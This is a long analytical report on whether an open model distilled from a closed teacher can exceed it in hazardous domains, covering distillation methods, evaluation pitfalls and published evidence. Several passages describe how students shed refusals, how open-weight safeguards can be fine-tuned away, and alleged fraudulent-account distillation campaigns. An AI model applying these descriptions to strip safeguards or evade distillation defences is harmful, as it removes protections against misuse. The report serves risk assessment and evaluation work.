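# Whether a distilled open model can exceed its closed teacher in a hazardous domain

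## What is distillation, and why does its ceiling matter for dangerous capabilities?

Distillation means training one AI model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Developers routinely use it to train a smaller, cheaper model to behave like a large, expensive one they have already built. They can also distill somebody else's model, with or without permission, because they need only its outputs, not a copy of the model.

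A language model is a large file of numbers, called weights. The maker of a closed model keeps that file on its own servers, and outsiders send text in and get text back. The maker of an open model publishes the file, so anyone can download it, run it and train it further. The strongest models are closed, but *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts the usual lag of open models at only several months.

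Suppose a developer trains an open student on the outputs of a closed teacher. Whether the student could become better than the teacher at something dangerous, such as breaking into computer systems or working with pathogens, depends on what exactly the student learns from. The natural first guess is that it could not, because a copy should not beat its original.

### How developers train a language model

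In pretraining, the first stage of training, the developer feeds the model an enormous body of text, including much of the public internet, and adjusts the weights so that the model gets better at predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one). According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific assessment by more than a hundred experts, this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The result is a base model, which has learned many facts and patterns but has not been trained to do what a user asks.

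Supervised fine-tuning comes next. The developer collects example answers and trains the model to reproduce them token by token. The examples can come from human experts or from another model. When they come from another model, supervised fine-tuning is the same thing as distillation.

Reinforcement learning needs no example answers. The model makes its own attempts at a problem, a verifier scores them, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The verifier might be a test suite for a computer program or a check against the known answer to a sum. Models that go through a lot of this training tend to write out a long stretch of working, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, before they answer.

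The training stages build on one another. CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a policy paper that argues for American countermeasures against unauthorised distillation, explains that a well fine-tuned model solves more of the problems it meets in reinforcement learning, and so has more successes to learn from. A teacher can supply text for pretraining, worked answers for fine-tuning, and grades for reinforcement learning. People call all of this distillation, and Interconnects' *The distillation panic* reasonably objects that this loose usage makes it hard to tell how much the teacher contributed to a finished model.

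### Three kinds of distillation

*Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) gave distillation its name and credited Rich Caruana and his collaborators with an earlier version of the idea. A very large network, or a group of networks whose predictions are combined, was accurate but needed too much computation to offer to many users. The paper noted that an image classifier gives every label a probability, and that the probabilities of the wrong labels also carry information. A classifier may give a picture of a BMW only a tiny probability of being a garbage truck, but that is still many times larger than the probability it gives to a carrot. A smaller student network can learn this from the teacher's probabilities, but not from the label "BMW" alone.

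The network computes a score $z_i$ for each label and turns the scores into probabilities:

$$q_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

$T$ is the temperature, normally 1. At a higher temperature, the probabilities flatten, and the differences among the wrong labels become large enough to learn from. The student trains to match the teacher's flattened probabilities at that temperature, then returns to a temperature of 1 after training.

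On handwritten digits, a large network (the teacher) made 67 errors on the test set, and a small one (the student) trained in the ordinary way made 146. Training the student to match the teacher's probabilities as well cut its errors to 74, closing about nine-tenths of the gap. In another experiment, the researchers removed every 3 from the student's training examples. After they corrected a single number in the student, its built-in bias against answering "3", it recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test. Its only information about 3s during training had come from the probabilities the teacher gave to "3" on images of other digits.

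So a student can learn things that no single example shows it, though Hinton and colleagues' student still performed slightly worse than its teacher. Their original distillation method also included a little training on the correct labels, which did not come from the teacher. They found that this helped, because a student that cannot match its teacher exactly does better to err toward the correct answer.

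In a language model the "label" is the next token, and the teacher assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Song and Zheng (2026), in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*, write the quantity that training tries to make small as

$$\ell(c) = -\sum_{a} q(a \mid c)\,\log \pi(a \mid c)$$

where $c$ is the text so far, $a$ runs over all possible next tokens, $q$ is the teacher's probability and $\pi$ the student's. It is smallest when the two sets of probabilities are equal. Nothing in the formula refers to whether a token is correct. A student that trained perfectly on it would be the teacher over again, mistakes included, and this is the best short argument for a ceiling.

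In distillation on the teacher's written text, the developer collects the teacher's answers and fine-tunes the student to reproduce them. Each position in an answer shows only the token the teacher picked, so each example carries less information than the teacher's full probabilities would. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* points out that sampled text is still an unbiased estimate of those probabilities, so the training has the same target but reaches it more slowly. In the company's test, a student with 8 billion weights reached 60% on AIME 2024, a set of competition math problems, after training on 400,000 prompts with model-written answers. The researchers estimated that reaching 70% would take about 2 million. The *International AI Safety Report* mentions a case that needed far fewer examples, in which about 1,000 from a leading model were enough to fine-tune a highly capable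 one. Presumably that works when the base model already has most of the skill.

Training on a teacher's text works less well as tasks get longer, because the student practises only on text the teacher wrote but in use has to continue from its own. After an early mistake, it is in a position its training never covered, where it is more likely to make another. Song and Zheng cite a worst-case result in which the error grows with the square of the task's length, so a task twice as long can produce up to four times the error.

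In on-policy distillation, the student writes text and the teacher scores each token by comparing the probabilities the two models gave it. If the teacher gave the token a higher probability than the student did, training makes it more likely in that position, and if lower, less likely. Thinking Machines compares training methods to ways of learning chess. Reinforcement learning is like playing without a coach and finding out only who won. Training on a teacher's text is like watching a grandmaster, whose games rarely reach the positions a beginner gets into. On-policy distillation is like having a coach grade every move you make.

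Distillation can take much less computation than reinforcement learning. The Qwen team, which develops a family of open models, reported results for a student that scored 55.0% on AIME 2024 after training on teacher text. Reinforcement learning raised that score to 67.6% using 17,920 hours of processor time, while on-policy distillation raised it to 74.4% using 1,800 hours.

In 2026 developers mostly use this kind of distillation on their own models. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) describes the common pattern, in which developers use reinforcement learning to train separate experts in fields such as mathematics and code, then distil them all into one student. The experts are usually the same size as the student. A teacher only needs to be better than the student at what it teaches, so a model can be a good teacher in one field and weak in another.

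### What a closed model shows and withholds

Two of these three kinds need probabilities that a closed service does not normally provide. *SODA* (2026) states that the standard on-policy methods cannot be used with a teacher that returns only text, and that the usual approach is plain fine-tuning on its answers. Researchers have built partial substitutes. *Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026) studies a setting in which the student still trains on its own answers, but feedback derived from the teacher's text replaces the missing probabilities. This feedback is coarser, typically one judgement on a whole answer, whereas a true on-policy teacher would score every token.

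The text is also incomplete. Companies typically obscure their models' full reasoning, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation*, a brief from an industry body. Users usually get a summary and the final answer. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* calls the hidden part "protected reasoning" and says it is protected because whoever extracts it can more easily reproduce the model's capabilities. The hidden reasoning does seem to help a student model. In an OpenAI test on coding and defensive security work, students trained on exact traces beat students trained on summaries, as summarised in O'Shei (2026), *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*.

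An outsider therefore gets only the least informative version of the signal, while the closed model's maker can use all of it to train its own students. Even so, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese developers of collecting over 16 million exchanges with its models through fraudulent accounts. A weak signal also doesn't determine how good the finished student will be. Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, argue that the value of distillation should be measured after the student has gone through reinforcement learning, since a serious developer would not stop at copying.

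### Hazardous domains, and why a student matters there

A domain is hazardous if competent help in it could let one person or a small group do grave harm to many others. Offensive cybersecurity, biology and chemistry are the standard examples. The *International AI Safety Report* cites a competition in which an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. It also reports that several developers released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological or chemical weapons. People use the same skills to fix software and develop medicines, so developers usually keep the ability in the model and control who can use it.

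They do this by training the model to refuse certain requests and by surrounding it with ordinary software that filters inputs and outputs, monitors for suspicious patterns and lets the company close an account.

The software surrounding the model stays on the maker's servers, so a student cannot inherit it. A student could in principle learn refusals, but only if the training text contained some, and a developer who collects worked solutions to programming problems collects very few. Anthropic considers distilled models "unlikely to retain" its safeguards. It has an interest in this claim because it sells a closed model, but the mechanism is fairly clear. Yu, Mamidanna and Gorlla (2026), in *What a Distilled Model Inherits From Its Teacher*, trained American open models on the outputs of a Chinese model that was heavily censored on political questions. The students got better at financial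 reasoning and did not become more censored. This is one company's study of political censorship, not of refusals to help with weapons, so it shows only that a student can learn a skill from its teacher without also learning the teacher's restriction.

A responsible developer can give the student new safeguards, but if the weights are open, anyone who downloads them can train the safeguards away and run the model without monitoring. The maker of a closed model that turns out to be too dangerous can restrict it or switch it off within the day, whereas open weights "cannot be recalled once released", according to the *International AI Safety Report*. This is why the *Singapore Consensus* asks evaluators to judge an open model by its worst case, meaning what it can do after someone has fine-tuned it for harm.

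Refusals partly limit distillation, because a teacher that declines hazardous requests produces no hazardous text for a student to copy. That leaves mostly related skills to learn, such as writing code, using tools or reasoning about science. The Frontier Model Forum considers this a risk in itself, since strong coding ability is a good part of what an attacker needs. How far these skills carry over to hazardous tasks has to be measured, and the answer may differ between software and laboratory work.

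### The ceiling

The *International AI Safety Report* says that distillation "cannot be directly used to advance state-of-the-art model capabilities" because it needs a teacher that already exists. This is hard to dispute for the frontier as a whole, though the word "directly" means the claim does not rule out indirect contributions. It also leaves open whether a student could surpass its teacher in a single field.

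If the teacher is a ceiling, a company that tests its closed model for dangerous abilities also learns the upper limit for every student of that model. Open models would always trail in dangerous fields, which would give defenders time to patch software or prepare countermeasures. If the teacher is not a ceiling, its test results don't establish that limit. A student could be worse than its teacher at law, translation and most other things and still be better at finding flaws in software. An overall lag of several months would not rule this out, because an overall score averages many skills and the danger comes from only one or two. This kind of specialisation is common in harmless fields. Thinking Machines observes that smaller models with stronger training often outperform larger generalists in the domain they trained for.

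A student at nine-tenths of its teacher's level may well be more dangerous than the teacher if anyone can download it and it has no refusals, while the teacher sits behind filters. The ceiling still matters because a student that can exceed its teacher calls for different precautions from one that can't. A company can treat tests of its own model as an upper bound on the capabilities of models distilled from it only if those models can't exceed their teacher.

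A student might surpass its teacher in four ways. Copying alone could be enough if the developer keeps only the teacher's best answers and the student learns to match their quality every time. Reinforcement learning after distillation could take the student further, because a verifier can score its answers without comparing them to the teacher's. Tools, and the software that connects a model to them, could let a weaker model finish tasks that a stronger one fails without them. Repeated attempts could favour a student that is cheap to run when only one of $k$ attempts needs to succeed. Researchers call the probability of at least one success in $k$ attempts pass@k.

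## What would count as exceeding the teacher?

Suppose a closed model answers 60% of the questions on a biology test, and an open student trained on its outputs answers 66%. Whether the student has exceeded its teacher depends on the test conditions, because the lead can disappear if the testers change how they run the teacher, how many attempts or how much compute each model gets, or where the questions come from.

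### Three versions of the teacher

The closed model as served is the version customers get, with its refusals and filters. Testing it with hazardous questions mostly measures how often it refuses. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports an extreme case in gpt-oss, an open model from OpenAI, where the researchers work. On a set of written questions about biological threats, where human experts score about 20%, the released model scored 0.0 because it refused to answer. After the researchers trained away its refusals and trained it further in biology, it scored above the experts. Some of that gain was new skill, but much of it came from removing the refusals. A student without refusals would beat a refusing teacher on this test even if it had far less knowledge.

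That comparison matters for who can get dangerous help, but it can't show whether the student is more capable than the teacher. For that, testers need the unrestricted teacher, meaning the closed model without its refusals and filters, which usually only its maker can run. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with such a version of o3, a closed OpenAI model. They treated its score as an upper bound on what an attacker could get from the served model by tricking it or by splitting a harmful request into innocent-looking parts. For cybersecurity they used ordinary o3, which refused only 0.7% of the time. With a more heavily guarded model, the safeguards would again hide some of the teacher's ability.

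The most demanding comparison is with the unrestricted teacher, given a large budget and its best scaffold (the software that supplies a model with tools, memory and repeated turns). OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes danger in these terms, concluding that the company's Astra model could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems "with the right tools and access".

If a student with an elaborate scaffold beats a teacher without one, the scaffold may account for the entire difference. Giving the teacher the same scaffold would test this. A company that uses its own test results as a safety limit faces a related problem. If it tested its model with only basic tools, the published score may not be an upper limit, because a student with better tools could exceed it while still being weaker than the teacher.

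An unequal comparison can still be informative when the result goes against its bias. Wallace and colleagues gave gpt-oss extra training that the comparison models didn't get, and expected most differences in setup to favour it. o3 still came out ahead on most tests, so its lead is fairly convincing. A lead for gpt-oss would have been much harder to interpret.

### One attempt or many

Pass@k, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts, becomes pass@1 when the model gets only one. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, then all $k$ fail with probability $(1-p)^k$, so

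$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

A model that succeeds on 5% of its attempts at some task has a 64% chance of at least one success in 20.

The formula holds for a single task, but it goes badly wrong if $p$ is an average over a whole test. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) reports that OpenAI's Codex model solved 28.8% of 164 programming problems with one attempt at each. With $p = 0.288$, the formula predicts that 100 attempts at each would solve practically all of them, but Codex solved only 70.2%, because some problems were much harder than others. On three problems printed in the paper as examples, its chance of success per attempt was 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. Even 100 attempts at the last one give only a 39% chance of success.

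Testers therefore calculate pass@k for each task and then average. They don't know $p$, and replacing it with the observed success rate gives an answer that is too low on average. The standard method is to make $n$ attempts, where $n$ is at least $k$, count the $c$ correct ones and calculate

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The fraction is the share of all possible groups of $k$ attempts that contain no correct one. With 2 correct attempts out of 10, this estimator gives a pass@5 of 0.78, whereas the simpler formula with a success rate of 0.2 gives 0.67. Chen and colleagues used 200 attempts per problem, which let them estimate pass@1, pass@10 and pass@100 from the same data.

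The ranking of two models can depend on $k$, the number of attempts allowed per task. For example, a teacher that always solves one of a test's two tasks and never solves the other scores 50% at any $k$. A student that succeeds on 10% of its attempts at either task scores 10% with one attempt and over 99% with 50.

Pass@k also assumes that someone can recognise the successful attempt. A further-trained version of Codex solved 37.7% of the problems with one attempt and 77.5% with 100 attempts when a test suite picked out the working program. It solved 44.5% when the researchers instead picked the program to which the model gave the highest average probability per token, so most of the benefit of repeated attempts depended on the test suite. A student's lead on pass@100 is therefore much more useful to someone who can check a result by running a program than to someone who needs a laboratory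 experiment.

### How much of the gap training closes

A useful way to express a student's progress is the gap recovered:

$$\text{gap recovered} = \frac{\text{student after}-\text{student before}}{\text{teacher}-\text{student before}}$$

If the student scores 20 before training and the teacher scores 60, a student score of 36 after training recovers 16 of the 40 points, or 0.4 of the gap. A score of 66 recovers 1.15 times the gap. A value above 1 means the student outscores the teacher.

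This adapts a measure from *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023), which studied strong models trained on the answers of weak ones. In their version, zero is the weak teacher's score, and 1 is the strong model's score after training on correct answers. When GPT-4 learned from a model at the level of the much older GPT-2, it typically recovered about half the gap on language tasks. A student at 0.5 on their measure is already well ahead of its teacher.

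The choice of teacher changes this result too. If the unrestricted teacher scores 80 with its best scaffold, the student at 66 has recovered 0.77 of the gap instead of 1.15. The ratio also exaggerates small differences when the student starts close to the teacher. A student that goes from 57 to 62 against a teacher at 60 has recovered 1.67 times the gap, though it leads by only two points.

The gap-recovered measure fails if the student outscored the teacher before training. With a teacher at 60, a student whose score training lowered from 62 to 58 would get a gap recovered of 2, so the raw scores need to appear beside the ratio. *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* (2024) gives the corresponding warning for the original version of the measure.

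### Matched budgets

A matched-budget comparison may give both models the same amount of money or computation for each task. The student can then make more attempts than the teacher if it is cheaper to run, as small models often are. *Knowledge Distillation Using Frontier Open-Source LLMs* (Shirgaonkar, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) estimates the cost of summarising 1,000 articles with Meta's Llama models. The teacher, with 405 billion weights and a detailed prompt, cost $8.74, while a student with 8 billion weights and a short prompt cost $0.36. For the price of one summary from the teacher, a user could get about 24 from the student.

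The size of the budget also matters. A student might lead when both models have a budget of $1 per task but trail at $100, if the teacher gains more from working longer. Both results would be correct, but neither includes the cost of training, which the developer pays once, so a comparison at equal budgets is of little help in judging who could afford to make the student.

### A benchmark, a domain and a whole task

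A student can almost match its teacher on one benchmark and be far behind on another. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives scores for a 7-billion-weight student of DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model. The student scored 92.8% on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, against the teacher's 97.3%. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, it scored 49.1% against 71.5%. Epoch AI also warns that developers may have optimised distilled models for particular benchmarks, leaving them weaker elsewhere.

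A model leads another across a domain only if it scores higher on tests of different skills in that domain, such as recalling facts, planning and spotting mistakes. The version of gpt-oss that Wallace and colleagues trained further had no such lead over o3, since it scored one point higher on one of their in-house biology tests and lower on the rest.

A student could have a better average than its teacher across the domain and still not finish more real tasks. If a task has ten steps that must all succeed, a teacher that completes each step 90% of the time finishes the task 35% of the time. A student that completes nine of the steps 99% of the time and the remaining one 30% of the time has a higher average per step, 92%, but finishes the task only 27% of the time. These figures assume that the steps are independent and that neither model can repair a mistake. In a hazardous domain, completing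 the whole task matters most, but it is also the hardest to test. Most of Wallace and colleagues' evaluations were harmless stand-ins for difficult steps.

### How false leads arise

The most direct way to produce a misleading lead is to train the student on material that closely resembles the test. *The Communication Bottleneck* (2026) tested how well models could express nested formulas as text. After training on arithmetic examples, all ten open models overtook Gemini 3.1 Pro, the strongest closed model tested. But those examples used the same operations and the same kinds of structure as the test. Training on a different kind of material also raised every open model's score, by 3.3 to 16.6 points, but did not close the gap to the frontier.

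Narrow training can produce a real lead, though. In *OraclePhys* (2026), a model with 8 billion weights learned from about 4,000 solved examples in structural engineering, then beat Claude Opus 4.8, which had seen none. The researchers called this comparison asymmetric and gave Opus 32 worked examples, but the small model still led by 0.30 on a scale that runs to 1. For a user who wants those engineering problems solved, the small model is better. But most tests of hazardous ability are proxies for some other ability, and training can raise the score without raising that ability.

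Leaked test items are the clearest case of this. A student can get the answers from the internet, from its training examples or from a teacher trained on them. In the last case, the student's developer may not know about the leak. Wallace and colleagues blocked websites with solutions to their security puzzles and left out the further-trained model's scores on puzzle sets used in its training. For one biology test, they asked specialists to write down laboratory procedures that they had used themselves and that weren't available online.

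A student can also appear to beat its teacher because the teacher was run at low effort. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Shirgaonkar and colleagues' teacher scored 33.81% with a plain prompt and 91.28% with one that asked it to reason step by step. The table lists four other datasets on which a student with 70 billion weights beat the teacher when both were given plain prompts.

| Dataset | Teacher, plain prompt | Teacher, step by step | Student, plain prompt |
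|---|---:|---:|---:|
| MultiArith | 93.33% | 100.00% | 98.89% |
| ConjNLI | 63.24% | 69.98% | 71.59% |
| HELP | 52.15% | 59.92% | 60.55% |
| QASC | 90.39% | 93.20% | 92.01% |

Only two of the student's four leads remain when the teacher reasons step by step, and both are small. The lead on HELP is about three questions out of 512. Distillation may not explain that lead, because the same student reached 60.90% before distillation when the researchers asked it to reason step by step. The student did learn to give better answers from a short prompt, which is useful for saving money, but this is poor evidence that it became more capable than its teacher.

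Small test sets can also produce a lead by chance. Suppose the student answers 124 of 200 questions correctly and the teacher answers 120, a lead of two percentage points. Treating the two scores as independent, the standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.62\times0.38}{200}+\frac{0.60\times0.40}{200}}\approx 0.049$$

The 95% confidence interval is the lead plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, so it runs from about 7.6 points behind to 11.6 points ahead. The result is compatible with a substantial lead for either model.

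Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends comparing the models question by question, since both tend to find the same questions hard. If both models answered 100 of the questions correctly, only the student answered another 24, and only the teacher another 20, the standard error would fall to about 3.3 points. The interval would then run from 4.5 points behind the teacher to 8.5 ahead, which still includes zero and so is not evidence of a lead. At this rate of disagreement, the testers would need about 2,100 questions for the interval around a two-point lead to exclude zero.

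The models' randomness adds to the uncertainty. *evalci* (2026) points out that one model's score can change between two runs by more than the reported gap between two models. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found that this noise is usually larger than the noise from the choice of questions. Testers can reduce this noise by asking each question several times and averaging the results, but many don't account for it properly. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that typical published standard errors are 40 to 60% too small. Correcting them would make confidence intervals roughly 1.7 to 2.5 times as wide.

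## Does copying a teacher's answers cap the student at the teacher's level?

Copying alone is the simplest of the four ways a student might surpass its teacher, and the one where a ceiling looks most certain. The arguments for a ceiling are good, but they assume that the student knows only what its teacher wrote and answers exactly as its teacher would. Neither assumption holds for real students, though they still perform worse than their teachers in most published tests.

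### The case for a cap

When a student trains on its teacher's probabilities, the training loss at each token splits into two parts:

$$-\sum_a q(a)\log\pi(a)=-\sum_a q(a)\log q(a)+\sum_a q(a)\log\frac{q(a)}{\pi(a)}$$

As before, $q$ is the teacher's probability for token $a$ and $\pi$ is the student's. The first term on the right is the teacher's uncertainty, which training the student can't change. The second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the student is from the teacher, so the loss rises when the student departs from the teacher, even to correct a mistake.

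Another argument concerns information. Let $W$ be the facts about the world, $M$ the teacher and $X$ the text it writes. If the text depends on the world only through the teacher, then

$$I(W;X)\le I(W;M)$$

where $I$, the mutual information, measures how much one thing reveals about another. If the teacher never learned the date of some battle, no amount of its text will teach that date to a student.

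In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) prove a version of the cap for a model that imitates several experts at once. With unlimited data, a perfect imitator learns the average of the experts' probabilities, so its expected score is the average of their scores, which can't be higher than the best expert's. With a single expert, the imitator gets that expert's score.

### A copy can drop random errors

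The proof assumes the imitator picks its answers at random according to the probabilities it learned. But a user can run a model at a low temperature, so that it nearly always gives its most likely answer.

Suppose a test has 100 questions. On 70 of them, the teacher gives the right answer 60% of the time, which makes it the commonest answer. On the other 30, the teacher is right 20% of the time, and one particular wrong answer is the commonest. The teacher's average score is

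$$0.70\times 0.60+0.30\times 0.20=0.48$$

A student that copies these probabilities exactly but always gives the most probable answer gets the 70 questions right and the 30 wrong. It scores 70%, 22 points above its teacher, using no information that the teacher lacked.

The teacher would also score 70% if its users ran it that way, so the student's lead only reflects how the testers ran the teacher. The student does worse on the 30 hard questions, where the chance of a right answer falls from 20% to zero. Further attempts don't help because the student repeats the same wrong answer, whereas the teacher, sampled 20 times per question, would produce at least one right answer on nearly all 100.

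For long answers, a low temperature isn't quite enough, because choosing the most likely token at each step doesn't always lead to the most common final answer. A developer can instead sample the teacher several times on each question and train the student on the most common final answer. The student then learns to give in one attempt an answer that the teacher needed several attempts to identify. This saves the user money, but the teacher would still match the student if the user sampled it several times and took its most common answer.

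Zhang and colleagues use "transcendence" to mean that a model outperforms every expert it learned from, and they produced it in chess. They trained small models, with 50 million weights, to predict the moves in online games between human players, leaving out games with players above a chosen rating. The models trained only on games between players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached about 1500 at a temperature close to zero. Much of the gain came from a few positions where a random choice risked a serious blunder. The share of moves that matched a strong chess engine's first choice rose from 22.6% to 29.6%.

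A third model, trained on games by players rated up to 1500, did not exceed that rating. The researchers suggest that weaker players make many different mistakes, which cancel out, while stronger players' moves are less varied. They measured the variety of moves in each set of games and found that it fell as the rating limit rose. This is a reason to expect a student to gain less from dropping its teacher's errors when the teacher is a frontier model, since the errors left after so much training are probably consistent. Zhang and colleagues also state that the effect removes errors and gives no evidence of solutions a human expert couldn't devise.

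### Knowledge from outside the teacher

A student can keep its lead in a fair comparison if it learns from several teachers with different strengths. Suppose every question has ten possible answers, and half the questions are about history and half about geography. Teacher A always gets history right and guesses at random on geography, while teacher B does the reverse, so each scores 55%. A student that learns equally from both gives the right answer with probability 0.55 and each wrong answer with probability 0.05. If it always gives its most likely answer, it scores 100%. Running either teacher at a low temperature wouldn't help, because a teacher that guesses at random has no most likely answer.

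The example depends on the weaker teacher guessing randomly. If B always gave the same wrong answer, the student would have to choose between two equally likely answers. Closed models learn from much of the same internet text and probably share many misconceptions, so the real benefit of combining them should be smaller. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) calls this mechanism skill selection. It also describes skill denoising, in which the model drops random errors, and skill generalization, in which it combines what different sources know. In the paper's experiments with simulated experts, several kinds of diversity in the training data helped the model outperform its sources.

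The student's own pretraining can also supply knowledge that the teacher lacks. Weak-to-strong generalization works this way. In Burns and colleagues' experiments, strong students outperformed their weak teachers because they already had most of the ability, and the teachers' flawed answers mainly showed them what the task was. *Improving Data and Parameter Efficiency of Neural Language Models Using Representation Analysis* (2025) attributes such gains to the student correcting some of the teacher's wrong labels and extending what it learned to cases the labels didn't cover.

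*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) proves that, under certain assumptions, a strong student outperforms its weak teacher by at least the amount they disagree. A student that always agreed with its teacher would perform no better than the teacher. The paper therefore warns against training the student for too long, because it starts to fit the teacher's errors. It also finds that the weak teacher's quality still limits the student.

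In those studies, though, the student was the more capable model. An open student of a closed frontier model usually starts out weaker overall, so it could benefit in this way only in a field where its own pretraining was better than the teacher's. A developer might achieve that in one field by pretraining the student on specialist text, but it's much less likely across all fields.

Filtering is a third source of outside information. If a developer takes ten answers to each question from the teacher that averages 48% and keeps only the correct ones, on average about 97 of the 100 questions will have at least one correct answer to train on. The developer learns which answers are correct from an answer key or a test suite rather than from the teacher's text, so the information argument no longer applies.

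In practice, filtering has helped less than this suggests. *OpenThoughts* (Guha, Marten and colleagues, 2025) reports more than 1,000 controlled experiments on how to build training sets for reasoning models. In the mathematics experiments, a student averaged 41.6 across eight benchmarks when trained on randomly chosen answers, and 40.0 when trained on answers that a GPT model had screened for errors. With an earlier dataset, removing answers that failed a check lowered the score of a 7-billion-weight student from 45.0 to 41.9, but raised the score of a 32-billion-weight student from 62.1 to 64.5.

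One likely reason is that filtering removes the hardest questions, because the teacher usually gets those wrong. Guha and colleagues found that selecting hard questions for the coding dataset improved results by about 6% over a random selection. A long attempt that ends in a wrong answer may also contain many sound steps.

### Apple's scaling laws

Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, measured how a student's quality depends on its teacher's. The researchers, mostly at Apple, trained models with 143 million to 12.6 billion weights. Some students were smaller than their teachers and some were larger. All of them started from nothing and trained on the teacher's full probabilities. The researchers then measured each model's loss on ordinary web text, where a lower loss means better prediction. A formula of this form fitted the results to within about 1%:

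$$L_S=L_T+g(L_T,\tilde L_S)\left(\frac{A}{N_S^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D_S^{\beta}}\right)^{\gamma}$$

$L_S$ is the student's loss and $L_T$ is the teacher's. $N_S$ is the number of weights in the student, and $D_S$ is the number of tokens it trained on. $\tilde L_S$ is the loss the student would have reached if trained on ordinary text without a teacher. $g$ is a longer expression that is always positive, and the remaining letters are positive constants. As the student and its training data grow, the second term shrinks towards zero and the student's loss approaches the teacher's. The teacher's size and training data affect the student only through the teacher's loss.

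Taken literally, this formula caps the student at the teacher's level, because the second term can never be negative. Yet some of the measured students beat their teachers. These students were larger than their teachers, and they led only when distillation data was limited. With more data, their loss rose back to the teacher's level. This fits the theoretical case for a cap, since a large student can reproduce its teacher's mistakes if it sees enough of them. Busbridge and colleagues say this explains where the student ends up but not how it first gets ahead.

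Busbridge and colleagues also observed a capacity gap, in which improving the teacher eventually makes the student worse. The divergence between the two models' probabilities grew as the teacher improved, so a better teacher was harder to imitate. *Towards the Law of Capacity Gap in Distilling Language Models* (2023) proposed that the student's size determines the best size for its teacher. Busbridge and colleagues treat this as a special case, because the gap in their data depends on how well each model can learn, and size is only part of that.

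These results support the theory behind the cap, but they can't show where an open student of a closed model would stop improving. Such a student has its own pretraining, gets only text from its teacher, and is usually much larger than most of the models in this study. A model's loss on web text only roughly predicts how well it solves hard problems.

### The DeepSeek-R1 students

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 and a family of smaller student models. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) reports that DeepSeek made the students by fine-tuning existing open models on about 800,000 examples prepared with R1, without reinforcement learning on the students. This makes them a fairly clean test of copying. Epoch AI lists the scores of the four students built on Qwen models.

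| Model | Weights used per token | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| 32B student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| 14B student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| 7B student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| 1.5B student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

No student matched R1 on any of the three tests. Even the smallest came fairly close on MATH. On AIME, the largest fell short by the equivalent of about two of the 30 questions.

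After adjusting for guessing, students of every size fell further short of their teacher on GPQA than on AIME. The two smaller students lost more raw points on AIME, but GPQA is a multiple-choice test with four options, so a model that knows nothing scores about 25%. AIME answers are whole numbers up to 999, which makes guessing almost useless. Counting only the points above chance on GPQA, the 32B student reached 80% of its teacher's level, the 7B student 52% and the 1.5B student 19%. On AIME, the same students reached 91%, 70% and 36%.

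This is probably because GPQA depends more on knowledge. A large set of worked solutions repeatedly demonstrates habits that help with thousands of problems, such as checking a result by a second method. But a fact about a particular molecule helps with very few problems and may never appear in the training examples, in which case the student must already have it from pretraining. Smaller models store fewer facts, and R1 has 671 billion weights, far more than any of these students, though it uses only 37 billion for each token. Epoch AI notes a similar weakness in OpenAI's "mini" models, which often do worse on tasks that need a lot of recall. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) anticipated that web access could substantially raise R1's score on GPQA.

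Better training examples also raised the score, so missing knowledge isn't the whole explanation. Guha and colleagues later trained a 7B student on 1.2 million examples written by a different teacher. It scored 53.7% on GPQA, against 33.2% for DeepSeek's 7B student in the same test. (Their testing setup gave DeepSeek's student a much lower score than the one in the table, so the two students can only be compared within this test.) Weak student scores in 2025 were therefore partly due to immature training methods rather than a fixed limit for models of that size.

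### From style to reasoning

Two years before R1, the common view was that copying could barely transfer ability. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), the usual source for this view, examined open models trained to imitate ChatGPT. It concluded that imitation improved their style, persona and ability to follow instructions, but did much less for factual accuracy, coding and problem solving. Crowd workers comparing the answers had trouble noticing this gap, which helps explain why the imitations had seemed so good.

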